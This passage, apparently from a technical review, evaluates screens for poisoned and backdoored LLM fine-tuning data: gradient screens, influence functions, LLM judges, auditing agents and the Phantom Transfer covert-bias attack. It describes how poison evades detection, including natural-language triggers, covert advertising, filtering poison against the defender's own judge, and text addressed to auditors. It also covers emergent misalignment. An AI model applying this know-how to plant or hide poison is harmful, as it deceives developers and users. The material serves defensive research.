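The dataset had 3,401 examples, 340 of them poisoned. If 340 poisoned examples were 55.6% of the flags, GradSentry flagged about 611 examples, including 271 of the 3,061 clean ones. That is a false-positive rate of 8.9%. At the same rate, a delivery with 0.25% poison would have a precision of

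0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.089 × 0.9975) = 0.027

or about 3%. In 100,000 records, a reviewer would have to find 250 poisoned examples among roughly 9,100 flags. The table repeats the calculation for the same trigger on all four datasets.

| Dataset | F1 | Precision at 10% poison | False-positive rate | Precision at 0.25% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 71.5% | 56% | 8.9% | 3% |
| NQ | 97.6% | 95% | 0.56% | 31% |
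| CoQA | 99.6% | 99% | 0.09% | 74% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.04% | 85% |

The last two rows are imprecise because they rest on four and two false alarms, respectively. But the results vary so widely across rows that a buyer can't predict the review workload without running the screen on trusted data similar to the delivery.

The choice of layer mattered here too. With gradients from different parts of a middle layer, the automatic threshold gave an F1 of 18% to 25%, compared with 18% for flagging every example at a 10% poison rate. For one of those parts, an ideal threshold would have raised F1 from 18% to 95%, so the scores were useful but the automatic threshold was badly placed.

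GradSentry also needs fairly little compute. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model of this size, screening 100,000 examples would take between half an hour and an hour and a half on a high-end processor.

### The trigger or the output?

GradSentry caught poisoned examples with a Biblical style as reliably as those with rare tokens. But every poisoned response ended with the same invitation to click a link, and the screen may have detected only that ending. The result therefore may not show that GradSentry can detect natural-language triggers.

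GradSentry computes each example's gradient separately, before the model has trained on the delivered data. A record therefore gets the same score whether its trigger occurs once in the data or 250 times, so the score can't reflect a link between a trigger, such as the name Michael, and a certain kind of response. A record that pairs the name with an ordinary response should get an ordinary score.

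The formula for G suggests that response length may explain much of the result. If training covers only the response, as is usual, each response token adds a rank-one matrix. A response of m tokens then gives at most m nonzero singular values, and H̄ can't exceed log m / log 16. This limit is 0.25 for two tokens, 0.50 for four and 0.65 for six, so a response needs at least seven tokens to score above 0.7. Answers to factual questions are often just a name or a date, while the added invitation alone is longer than seven tokens. GradSentry could therefore have made many of its detections by separating long responses from short ones.

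If so, it would do much worse on general instruction data, where clean responses often run to hundreds of tokens and the limit no longer separates clean examples from poisoned ones. Longer clean answers might also explain the false alarms on WebQA.

Zhao and colleagues tried to disguise the poisoned examples by adding more ordinary text to them, and GradSentry's recall stayed at 100%. They explain that the ending dominates the gradient and that changes to the prompt can't mask it. The result is good evidence that GradSentry would catch the same ending again, but it also supports the suspicion that the trigger contributed little. They claim robustness only to the disguises they tested.

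GraCeFul probably depends on the fixed output as well. Identical endings add similar terms to every poisoned gradient, which pulls the poisoned examples into a tight cluster. Wu and colleagues justify the method by arguing that a backdoor maps many inputs to one output. That isn't true of a backdoor that gives Michael a different outdated bird name each time.

A convincing test would combine a natural-language trigger with varied, plausible responses. As of October 2026, no such test seems to have been published for either gradient screen. Improta's study uses varied, plausible responses but no trigger, and it covers only representation methods and small code models. Four representation screens have also failed to find covert bias. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes backdoors triggered by references to Joe Biden and by Gen-Z slang, but it tests whether a defender can tell that a finished model is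 poisoned, not whether they can identify the records responsible. For preference data, *GREAT* (2025) uses angry language as a trigger and concludes that such poison is hard to isolate with standard filtering.

A developer can use three sets of seeded examples to test whether a screen is detecting the trigger or only a fixed ending. The first set has a natural-language trigger and a fixed ending, and the second has the same trigger with varied, plausible responses. The third has no trigger, only a harmless ending of the same length, such as an offer to answer further questions. A screen that flags the first and third sets but misses the second is detecting the ending.

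Plotting H̄ against response length for the reference set is even easier and needs no seeds. If H̄ rises with length, the screener should compare each record only with others of similar length, then measure recall again on the seeds with plausible responses.

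## Influence functions and tracing from a known bad behaviour

GraCeFul and GradSentry need no example of the bad behaviour, but a screener who has one can use gradients to look for the training examples that made it more likely. For example, a trial model trained on the delivery might refuse to give a user called Michael a cake recipe. An influence function estimates how that output would change if one training example had more or less weight in training.

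The direct way to find out whether an example caused a bad behaviour is to remove it, train again and compare the two models. Testing every example in a delivery of 100,000 this way would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s for much simpler models, replace the retraining with a calculation on the gradients of a single trained model.

### The calculation

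Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, give the standard derivation. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. Giving example k a small extra weight ε changes the quantity to minimise to

(1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(zₖ, θ)

The best parameters then shift slightly, and the loss on a chosen test output changes by roughly ε times

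I = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gₖ

Here g_test is the gradient of the loss on the bad output being tested, and gₖ is the gradient of the loss on the training example or preference pair. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction the parameters can move. One example can shift the parameters further in a flat direction than in a sharply curved one, where even a small move makes the model fit the other examples much worse.

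When I is negative, giving the example more weight lowers the loss on the bad output and so makes that output more likely. The screener looks for the most negative values. Removing an example is the same as setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted change in loss is −I/N.

A two-parameter example shows what the Hessian does. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 1) and the Hessian is diagonal, with curvature 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for the other.

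| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with test gradient | After dividing by curvature | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 3/10 = 0.3 | −0.3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1/0.1 = 10 | −10 |

A looks three times as important as B by the dot product alone, but B is 33 times as important as A when the curvature is included. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, removing B should raise the loss on the bad output by about 0.01, and removing A should raise it by about 0.0003.

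For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 49 billion billion entries, so nobody calculates it in full. Methods such as LiSSA, DataInf and EK-FAC approximate its effect, often only for the small matrices that LoRA adds. They usually add a constant λ, called damping, to every diagonal entry, because the Hessian may not be invertible otherwise. Damping weakens the correction for curvature. In the example, any λ above 4.85 puts A back in first place.

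### Dropping the Hessian

Gradient similarity leaves H out and ranks training examples by the dot product of the two gradients. This amounts to asking what one more training step on the example would do to the bad output. TracIn adds up the same product over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and weights each by the learning rate ηₜ at that point:

TracIn = Σ ηₜ g_test(θₜ) · gₖ(θₜ)

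Some versions use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients so that examples with large gradients don't dominate. In the two-parameter case, A and B then tie at 0.71, so the same two training gradients have now been ranked three different ways.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that such disagreements often arise because the methods measure different things, not because of errors. On a simple image classifier, the ranking by the effect of one training step and the ranking by the inverse Hessian had a rank correlation of 0.04, which is close to no relationship.

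TracIn and its relatives also make errors because they assume that each training step follows the gradient directly. Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter and carries momentum over from earlier steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.16 to 0.33 for a method that makes the same assumption as TracIn, and 0.28 to 0.67 for their own method, which accounts for AdamW. Both did worst at the highest learning rate. The uncorrected method was more elaborate than TracIn because it modelled how later steps change the effect of an earlier one.

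### Tests with known triggers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested tracing on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama2 and Mistral, which they fine-tuned with LoRA on data containing one, three or five trigger phrases, such as "sudo mode". Each of four methods ranked the training examples, starting from an output that a trigger had set off. LiSSA, DataInf and plain gradient similarity used gradients. The fourth method, representation similarity, instead compares the model's internal vector for the test case with its vector for each training example.

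In the table, accuracy is how often the top-ranked training example had the same trigger as the test case. Coverage is the share of the top c training examples that had that trigger, where c is the total number of training examples with it.

| Model | Triggers | Accuracy, gradient methods | Accuracy, representation similarity | Coverage, gradient methods | Coverage, representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
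| Llama2 | 1 | 72–73% | 100% | 73–76% | 99.9% |
| Llama2 | 3 | 33–52% | 100% | 21–35% | 99.1% |
| Llama2 | 5 | 26–43% | 100% | 25–27% | 91.3% |
| Mistral | 1 | 79–82% | 100% | 73–79% | 98.3% |
| Mistral | 3 | 31–39% | 100% | 28% | 94.6% |
| Mistral | 5 | 16–20% | 95.7% | 18–19% | 88.9% |

The drop between one trigger and five may overstate the problem for a buyer, because a poisoned example with a different trigger counts as a miss even though a screener would want to find it. If the five triggers were equally common, examples picked at random from the poisoned ones would have the right trigger 20% of the time, which is close to the coverage of the gradient methods. So these figures can't show whether the methods missed the poison or found it but confused the triggers.

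In another test, which had no trigger, the gradient methods did lose most of their accuracy when harmful examples were rare. Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones and traced harmful answers back to them. When half the examples were harmful, the top-ranked one was harmful in 83% to 95% of cases. When 20 out of 250 were harmful, accuracy on Llama2 was 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% for the three gradient methods, no better than the 8% expected from picking at random. On Mistral it was between 10% and 21%. Coverage was 10% to 14%, so only two or three of the 20 highest-ranked examples were harmful.

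Representation similarity ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time in the 8% test. The paper describes this as an identification rate of nearly 100% across all settings, but that figure covers only the top-ranked example. Coverage was 51% on Llama2 and 16% on Mistral, where about 17 of the 20 top-ranked examples were harmless. Deleting the top 20 would therefore leave about half of the harmful examples on Llama2 and most of them on Mistral.

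The test also suited representation similarity because the harmful and harmless prompts differed in subject. The harmful ones came from a collection of requests about crimes and similar topics, and the harmless ones came from a general instruction dataset. An ordinary search for similar text might have done nearly as well.

### Why influence functions did badly

Li and colleagues propose three causes. One is that damping swamps the curvature, so the inverse Hessian becomes almost the same as dividing everything by λ, and the calculation turns into gradient similarity. In their tests LiSSA did often score almost exactly the same as gradient similarity. But their formula for the remaining error, ‖H‖/λ², holds only where the curvature is much smaller than the damping. For a direction with curvature h, the exact error is

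h / (λ(h + λ))

With λ = 0.1 in the two-parameter example, their formula gives an error of 1,000, while the exact figure is 9.9.

The second is that the derivation assumes training has reached a minimum, and it is hard to know when fine-tuning has done so. When the team repeated the tracing at different points in training, the gradient methods had low and unstable accuracy, while the accuracy of representation similarity stayed high.

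The remaining cause they propose is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the attack success rate rose from 0.24% to 91% with the harmful data and only to 0.48% with the harmless data. However, two changes of equal length can point in different directions, and the influence formula accounts for direction by multiplying by the test gradient, which weakens the argument.

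### Which part of the bad output to trace

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* points to an unexamined choice in the earlier tests, which is how to express the bad behaviour as the single number the screener needs. Most studies use the loss averaged over the whole response, but if only a few words are bad, that average mostly reflects the rest.

In the paper's conditional-backdoor test, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with an explanation followed by the letter of the answer. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase appeared under one kind of heading and the final letter was wrong. In another 500, similar phrases appeared under a different heading and the letter was correct. The fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer 80.9% of the time when the trigger phrase and the first kind of heading were both present, and was about 94% accurate otherwise.

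For each method, the team removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained.

| Method and what it traced | Poisoned share of the top 500 | Attack success rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 50% | 56% |
| TracIn, loss on the explanation | 11% | 80% |
| TracIn, score of the answer letter | 84% | 5% |
| Gradient similarity, score of the answer letter | 22% | 80% |
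| Representation similarity | 49% | 57% |
| Random choice | 11% | 81% |

When TracIn traced the one wrong token, removing the examples it flagged brought the attack success rate to 5%. Removing every poisoned example would have had the same result, so the 78 or so that TracIn missed made no measurable difference. Plain gradient similarity may have failed because it used only the final model, in which poisoned examples that have been fully learned produce only small gradients. TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints.

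The results varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the backdoor worked only 49% of the time, the best version of TracIn ranked 47% of the poisoned examples in its top 500, and representation similarity ranked 58% in its top 500.

On Qwen3-8B, representation similarity partly detected the trigger phrase rather than the wrong answer. It flagged 21% of the harmless examples that contained a trigger phrase, twice as many as random choice would have. This would be a problem if the trigger were a name like Michael. In a separate test, where some examples had wrong answers and no trigger, it did no better than chance. Its excellent results in 2024 probably depended on poison that differed from the clean data in subject or wording.

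In a free-text response, the equivalent of the answer letter might be the burger chain's name in a restaurant recommendation. A screener can restrict the trace to those words, but must first recognise them as the problem.

Deleting highly ranked examples doesn't always work this well. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary fine-tuning examples that affected how often a model admits it can't answer a question. In four models, deleting the 2.5% of examples with the most extreme scores, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those same examples changed the behaviour much more reliably than rewriting responses in randomly chosen examples. A planted backdoor may be easier to remove by deletion because it depends on a small, distinct set of examples, whereas many ordinary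 examples can teach a model to admit ignorance. The ranking may still be right even if the behaviour survives the deletion.

### Starting from a single failure

A screener may have only one bad output to work from. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this case, tested on image classifiers. The method uses EK-FAC to calculate every training image's influence on one misclassified test image. It then alters the test image, for instance by blurring or rotating it, gives it a random label and calculates the influence again. These changes should break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the influence scores of poisoned images should fall sharply. The method repeats this with different alterations and flags the images whose scores fall far enough almost every time.

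In a test with 125 poisoned images among 50,000, where the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image, Δ-Influence found all 125 but also flagged about 4,200 clean images, a precision of 2.9%. EK-FAC on its own found 97% of the poisoned images with a precision of 0.9%, flagging around 13,000 images in total. Across three attacks and two datasets, removing the images that Δ-Influence flagged and retraining brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases. EK-FAC and activation clustering each did so in three.

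One of the attacks left the labels correct and changed the images too faintly to see. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. Removing the missed 81% instead left the attack succeeding every time. Most of the missed images evidently had no effect on the attack, so recall was again a poor guide to whether the screen had worked.

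Tracing is more precise when it starts from more failures. In a test on larger photographs with 10% of the training data poisoned, precision rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five.

A text version of the method would have to swap the response and reword the prompt, which *Δ-Influence* doesn't test. It's unclear how a screener would choose rewordings that remove an unknown natural-language trigger. The team chose its thresholds on a validation set, and a buyer would need to plant known poisoned examples to do the same.

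### When nobody has seen the bad behaviour

After delivery, a screener usually has no bad output to trace. They may suspect a certain behaviour without knowing what triggers it, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* includes a test of that situation. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across the whole ranking of examples. A random ranking scores about 0.10 because 10% of the examples were poisoned.

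Tracing the answer letter with TracIn scored 0.87 when the test question included both the trigger and the attacker's answer. With the attacker's answer but no trigger, it scored 0.31, and no other method did better. Representation similarity fell from 0.49 to 0.075, slightly worse than chance. Guessing the behaviour correctly therefore helps somewhat, but the method loses most of its effectiveness without the trigger.

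The screener can instead test a trial model to see whether any prompt sets off the backdoor by accident. This has virtually no chance of working for a random string, but it could well work for a natural-language trigger. If one in 500 test prompts happens to contain the trigger, 1,000 prompts have an 86% chance of including it at least once. Someone must still notice that the answer is wrong, and the trial model must have learned the backdoor, which may require training on the full planned mixture.

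In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) traced a trained model's outputs in this way to study emergent misalignment that appeared without a trigger. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as harmful career advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They asked the fine-tuned model 44 questions ten times each and had another language model score the answers. They gave good and bad answers opposite signs in the calculation, which cancels what all the answers share, such as being in English, and leaves what distinguishes the harmful ones.

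A model trained on 5,900 examples, all giving bad career advice, answered harmfully about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence reduced this to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made hardly any difference. The influence scores therefore helped identify which examples mattered most, although most of the harmful behaviour remained. EK-FAC worked slightly better than cosine similarity. Scores from one model also helped filter another model's data, but less than the second model's own scores did.

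When the team mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a model that classifies text as harmful or safe, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Classifying the text was the better way to find harm that was visible in it, but filtering by EK-FAC changed the trained model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard.

Tracing from a record that another screen has flagged may be unreliable. *Δ-Influence* tested this kind of tracing on the attack with correct labels, starting from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image. On one dataset, it found 84% of the poison and retraining removed the attack. On the other, it found 8% and the attack still succeeded every time. It's probably safer to give the trial model prompts similar to the one in the flagged record and trace from any bad answer.

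### A general set of unsafe responses

The screener could also trace from a large collection of known bad responses, in the hope that the gradients of any harmful training data resemble some of them. This requires a gradient for every example in the delivery. In October 2026, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, introduced SimpleLoRIF, which makes that affordable. It works on the last four blocks of the model's layers:

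1. For each layer, compress the gradient with a fixed random projection into a 32-by-32 matrix, which has 1,024 numbers.
2. Approximate that matrix by two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, whose products reproduce it as closely as possible.
3. Score a training example against a target response by adding up (u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂) over the layers.

If each block has the usual seven layers of this kind, that comes to about 1,800 numbers per example, compared with two million for GraCeFul. Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors, using gradients from a small model with 600 million parameters.

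SimpleLoRIF omits the Hessian because, the paper argues, filtering needs only a ranking of examples, not an accurate estimate of each one's effect. But omitting the Hessian can also change the ranking, as it did for A and B, so the shortcut needs empirical evidence to justify it.

One team tested two models that had become emergently misaligned after other researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. The team collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then checked whether 6,000 insecure code examples had gradients closer to those answers than 6,000 matched secure ones did. The AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. If the scores for secure and insecure code followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of the secure examples would catch about 10% of the insecure ones with the Qwen model and 47% with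 the Mistral model. At a poison rate of 0.25%, precision would be 0.5% and 2.3%, respectively.

The insecure code contains no general harmful content, so any connection is interesting. These tests are also closer to a buyer's problem than most in this area, because the examples have no fixed trigger or repeated ending. However, the two models had already learned the bad behaviour, and each test used the model's own harmful answers.

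In their main filtering test, Reddy and colleagues created SafeTulu by removing the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were closest to those of 43,469 unsafe responses from a public safety dataset. They compared it with a version from which an LLM judge, Qwen 3 8B, had removed 20% after rating the safety of each example's content from 0 to 5. The table shows how often GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request, succeeded against models trained on each version.

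| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | LLM judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu did better than the judge on all three small models, and capability scores stayed about the same overall. On the largest model, the advantage was only 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6 or 0.7 on each figure, and removing a random 20% also helped.

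This experiment tested methods on benign-looking data that weaken a model's safety. Nobody had planted a backdoor in Tulu 3, so the experiment gives no recall or false-positive rate for poisoned examples. The judge was at a disadvantage because it rated the text's content, and these examples mostly looked harmless. In the mixture of good and bad advice that Paulo and colleagues used, the harm was obvious from the text, and the content classifier was better at picking out the bad examples.

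The removed 20% is about 188,000 examples, far too many to read. Some look like data a developer would want to keep. SimpleLoRIF removed 39% of one subset about jailbreaks, including a plain refusal of an illegal request. The refusal's gradient may have resembled those of unsafe responses because the subject was the same.

The choice of target responses also limits what the screener can find. Reddy and colleagues tried only one set, and there is no reason to expect a burger advertisement to have a gradient like that of a dangerous answer. To look for covert advertising, the screener would need a set of covert advertisements, and would need another set for each other behaviour of concern.

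## Review by language models

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether data are suspect. It can look for covert advertising without a collection of examples, using only a one-sentence instruction, such as "flag any answer that recommends a company the user didn't ask about", or a request to look for anything odd. The table compares three ways to use an LLM judge.

| Procedure | Input | Output | What drives the cost | Typical errors |
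|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each record alone | One record and some instructions | A score or a yes/no answer per record | One call per record, or several if the judge votes | Misses records that look normal in isolation; flags legitimate answers on sensitive subjects |
| Finding themes, then filtering | A sample of records, then each record with the themes found | A description of the suspected poison and a yes/no answer per record | One long call, then one call per record | Misses poison that is too rare in the sample; settles on a wrong theme and filters by it |
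| Auditing with an agent | The whole file, the original model and a trial model, all reached through tools | A risk score for the whole delivery, with reasons | Number of turns, summaries of the data, and the trial training run | Reads few records directly; flags harmless data; gives different scores in repeated audits |

### One record at a time

Judging each record in a separate call is simple but can be wasteful, because the instructions are repeated every time. If 100,000 records average 300 tokens, the records total 30 million tokens, and 400 tokens of instructions per call add another 40 million. Putting several records in one call saves money, but the judge may then compare them with one another instead of applying the same standard to each.

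This procedure works well when the harm is visible in the text. The classifier WildGuard almost perfectly separated the good advice from the bad in Paulo and colleagues' mixture. Draganov and colleagues gave a judge, GPT-5.1-mini, full descriptions of two published attacks, one that gives a model a Hitler persona and one involving Israeli dishes. The judge caught every poisoned record in both, with false-positive rates of 0.07% and zero. A word-frequency screen found none of the poison in the dishes dataset, even with a clean version of the data for comparison.

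The results are much worse when each poisoned record is reasonable on its own. The quality judge in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* caught 4% of the poison, and a judge that rated content safety protected small models less well than Reddy and colleagues' gradient filter. A sensible restaurant recommendation contains nothing that a check for quality or safety would flag. Instructions that describe covert advertising would help, but the developer would have to think of that attack first.

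### Looking for themes first

A language model that reads many records together can detect repetition across them. Draganov and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-5.1-mini read up to 1,000 randomly chosen records. The prompt included the dataset's purpose and a warning that the dataset might contain no poison. The model described any poison it suspected, then checked every record against that description in a second stage.

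On a conventional backdoor dataset, whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick", this procedure caught all the poisoned records but also flagged 6% of the others. According to the paper, these false alarms were misaligned records without the trigger, so a developer might have wanted to see them anyway. In the earlier example of 100,000 records with 250 poisoned, a 6% false-positive rate would still mean nearly 6,000 false alarms and a precision of 4%.

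Random sampling works poorly when poison is rare. A random 1,000 records from that delivery contain 2.5 poisoned ones on average, with only an 11% chance of five or more. Three refusals to people called Michael won't look like a theme among 1,000 records. Sampling by type of response helps. If the delivery has 5,000 refusals and 250 of them are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 refusals contains about 50 poisoned ones, and a judge has a fair chance of detecting the repeated name.

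A wrong description also causes errors in the second stage, because the judge applies it to the whole delivery. It's worth having a person read the description before paying for 100,000 calls, and running the first stage on several samples to see whether the same theme appears each time.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to read data or run tests and chooses each step itself. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests one built on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent is meant for companies that let outsiders fine-tune their models and want to catch those who do it to remove safeguards. But it works from the data and the model before and after training, which a buyer with a trial model would also have.

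It could use these tools:

- read one chosen record at a time;
- get a summary of the whole file, for which a cheaper model read every chunk of 100 records and copied out suspicious ones, and another call condensed the results;
- send the same prompt to both models and compare the answers;
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests;
- run a tailored version of the benchmark, for example with a suspected trigger added to each request;
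- write and run Python code.

The agent ended each run by giving the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues ran the agent 20 times on each of 13 fine-tuned models.

Eight of the models were trained on attack datasets. Two of these datasets paired harmless examples with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that later worked as a jailbreak, and two taught the model to communicate in coded messages. One hid ten bad examples among 990 ordinary ones. Two contained insecure program code, one with a trigger and one without, and the last contained number lists from a misaligned teacher model. The five harmless datasets were two general instruction sets, one about proteins and disease, one in Kashmiri, and one of insecure code written for teaching. A standard content filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets.

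The agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate when it had every tool available. The table shows how detection depended on the tools.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
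| Reading, questioning, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Reading, questioning, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same with summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these with Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data was by far the most useful single tool, because the agent learned from it what to test. The agent often worked out a trigger or a code from a few records, then used it to get a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model. Questioning the models without having seen the data was almost useless. The summaries made it possible to find the ten bad examples among 990.

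The headline figure is fragile, though. Each row uses 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. With all the tools, allowing that one false alarm raises detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. The combination of reading, questioning and the tailored benchmark has a lower detection rate at 1% but looks like a safer choice, since it detected 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms. The thresholds also came from the same audits that the table reports.

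The 100 audits covered only five datasets, with 20 repeats on each, so the false-positive rate is hard to apply to a new delivery. The agent tended to give the protein dataset high scores because it misclassified the contents as false medical information. If it made a similar error on a buyer's clean data, most audits of that data could produce false alarms.

Egler and colleagues ran ten audits with only the tools for reading and questioning, then gave the reports to another agent, which could investigate further before setting a final score. This raised the detection rate with no false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit with those two tools took about 24 turns and cost about $1, less than 1% of the cost of the average fine-tuning run in the study. Most buyers could therefore afford ten audits, though the trial model costs much more than the audit.

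Scale is a bigger problem than price. In 24 turns the agent can read at most 24 records, and if 0.25% of the delivery is poisoned, the chance that 24 random records include a poisoned one is about 6%. Summaries cover the whole delivery, but in separate chunks. With 100 records per chunk, a delivery of 100,000 records makes 1,000 chunks, and if 250 poisoned records are spread randomly among them, only about 26 chunks contain more than one. The ten bad examples in the study were strange enough to be noticed individually, because they told the model to take on an absolutely obedient persona. A single refusal to Michael is not strange enough to be noticed that way. Sorting the records by type of response before dividing the file into chunks would bring such refusals together.

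The agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, but it caught the number lists least often. The backdoor used a fixed marker string as its trigger, which is easy to recognise in the data. Egler and colleagues expect that the agent may miss triggers based on meaning and clean-label poison. They also warn that a dataset could contain text addressed to the auditor, such as a claim that the data are safe. Their attempts to distract the agent failed, but the same risk applies to any judge that reads the records. A buyer can test for it with a few planted examples.

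The agent's safety instructions were to check whether the fine-tuned model refused harmful requests and whether it answered harmless ones in a harmful way. A model poisoned to recommend one burger chain would pass both checks. A buyer would have to rewrite the instructions around the harms that matter for its own product, and the published detection rates wouldn't apply to the new version.

### A bias that judges miss

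The hardest published test of these screens is Phantom Transfer, the attack behind the pro-British dataset. The poison again consists of filtered short answers, which covertly favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. In the table, "uninformed" screens use no information about the attack. The informed judge received a description of the target and the method, and the informed word-frequency screen compared the dataset with a clean version of it.

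| Screen | Caught in the "BadMagick" dataset | Flagged in a clean dataset | Caught in the four covertly biased datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, uninformed | 100% | 3.6% | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word frequency, informed | Not reported | Not reported | 4.3–5.4% |
| Judge, uninformed | 100% | 7.8% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Judge, informed | Not reported | Not reported | 1.4–5.8% |

The team set the uninformed word-frequency screen to flag about 5% of clean data, so catching 4% or 5% of the poison is no better than chance. The screen mostly flagged things like code formatting.

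The uninformed judge flagged a larger share of the clean dataset than of any poisoned one. It looked for different themes in each dataset, some unrelated to the poison. In the pro-Catholic data, it flagged a random password, the first four digits of a credit card number and a headline about the death of Will Smith. A buyer who assumed that fewer flags meant cleaner data would have chosen a poisoned dataset over the clean one.

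In the pro-British data, the informed judge flagged a list of fruits rich in vitamin C ("Oranges. Strawberries. Blackcurrants."), an equation relating two variables ("y = mx + c"), and a marketing tip that spelled "optimisation" with an s. An American would more likely write "y = mx + b", so the judge may well have found real traces of the instructions. None of these examples is a reason to reject a record, and the judge found nothing to flag in at least 94% of the records in each dataset.

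This failure is partly due to the screen using the same model that the team had used to select the poison. While making the poison, the team had GPT-5.1-mini rate every record three times and kept only those it rated zero each time. A different judge might have caught more. But an attacker can buy access to the same commercial judges as the developer, so a real screen could face the same problem, and a developer benefits from keeping its choice of judge private.

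The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on each version of the data.

| Treatment of the data | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 66% | 46% | 65% |
| Random 10% removed | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Word frequency, informed | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| Judge, uninformed | 62% | 74% | 34% | 47% |
| Judge, informed | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
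| Paraphrasing | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Trained classifier | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points can easily be due to chance. Removing a random tenth of the data changed the UK figure by that much.

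Paraphrasing did best overall. GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every response, for example changing "Bin liners" to "Trash bags", which removes a British word. The attack success rate, averaged over four student models and all four targets, fell to 36%, compared with 51% for untreated data and less than 1% after clean training. Many of the answers are so short that there is little to rewrite ("Charlotte Bronte." became "By Charlotte Bronte."). Paraphrasing also doesn't change the choice of content, so a list that favours blackcurrants still favours them afterwards. It doesn't identify poisoned records, and the developer trains on another model's wording instead of the text it bought.

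The team trained a 4-billion-parameter classifier on thousands of labelled examples of clean data and of each of the four kinds of poison, an advantage that no buyer has. They then discarded every record that the classifier didn't label as clean. This stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still worked. The classifier chose the right one of five classes for about 40% of held-out records, according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives roughly 30%. Guessing would get 20% right.

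### How far the result applies

The main datasets were poisoned throughout, which matters most for the representation screens. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for a minority of records that differ from the rest. These datasets had no clean majority, so whatever the screens removed, every remaining record was still poisoned. The vectors also came from a general-purpose text encoder, not from a model that had trained on the data. The results suggest that these screens won't make a wholly poisoned dataset safe. They provide little evidence about whether the screens could find a few hundred covertly biased records among clean ones.

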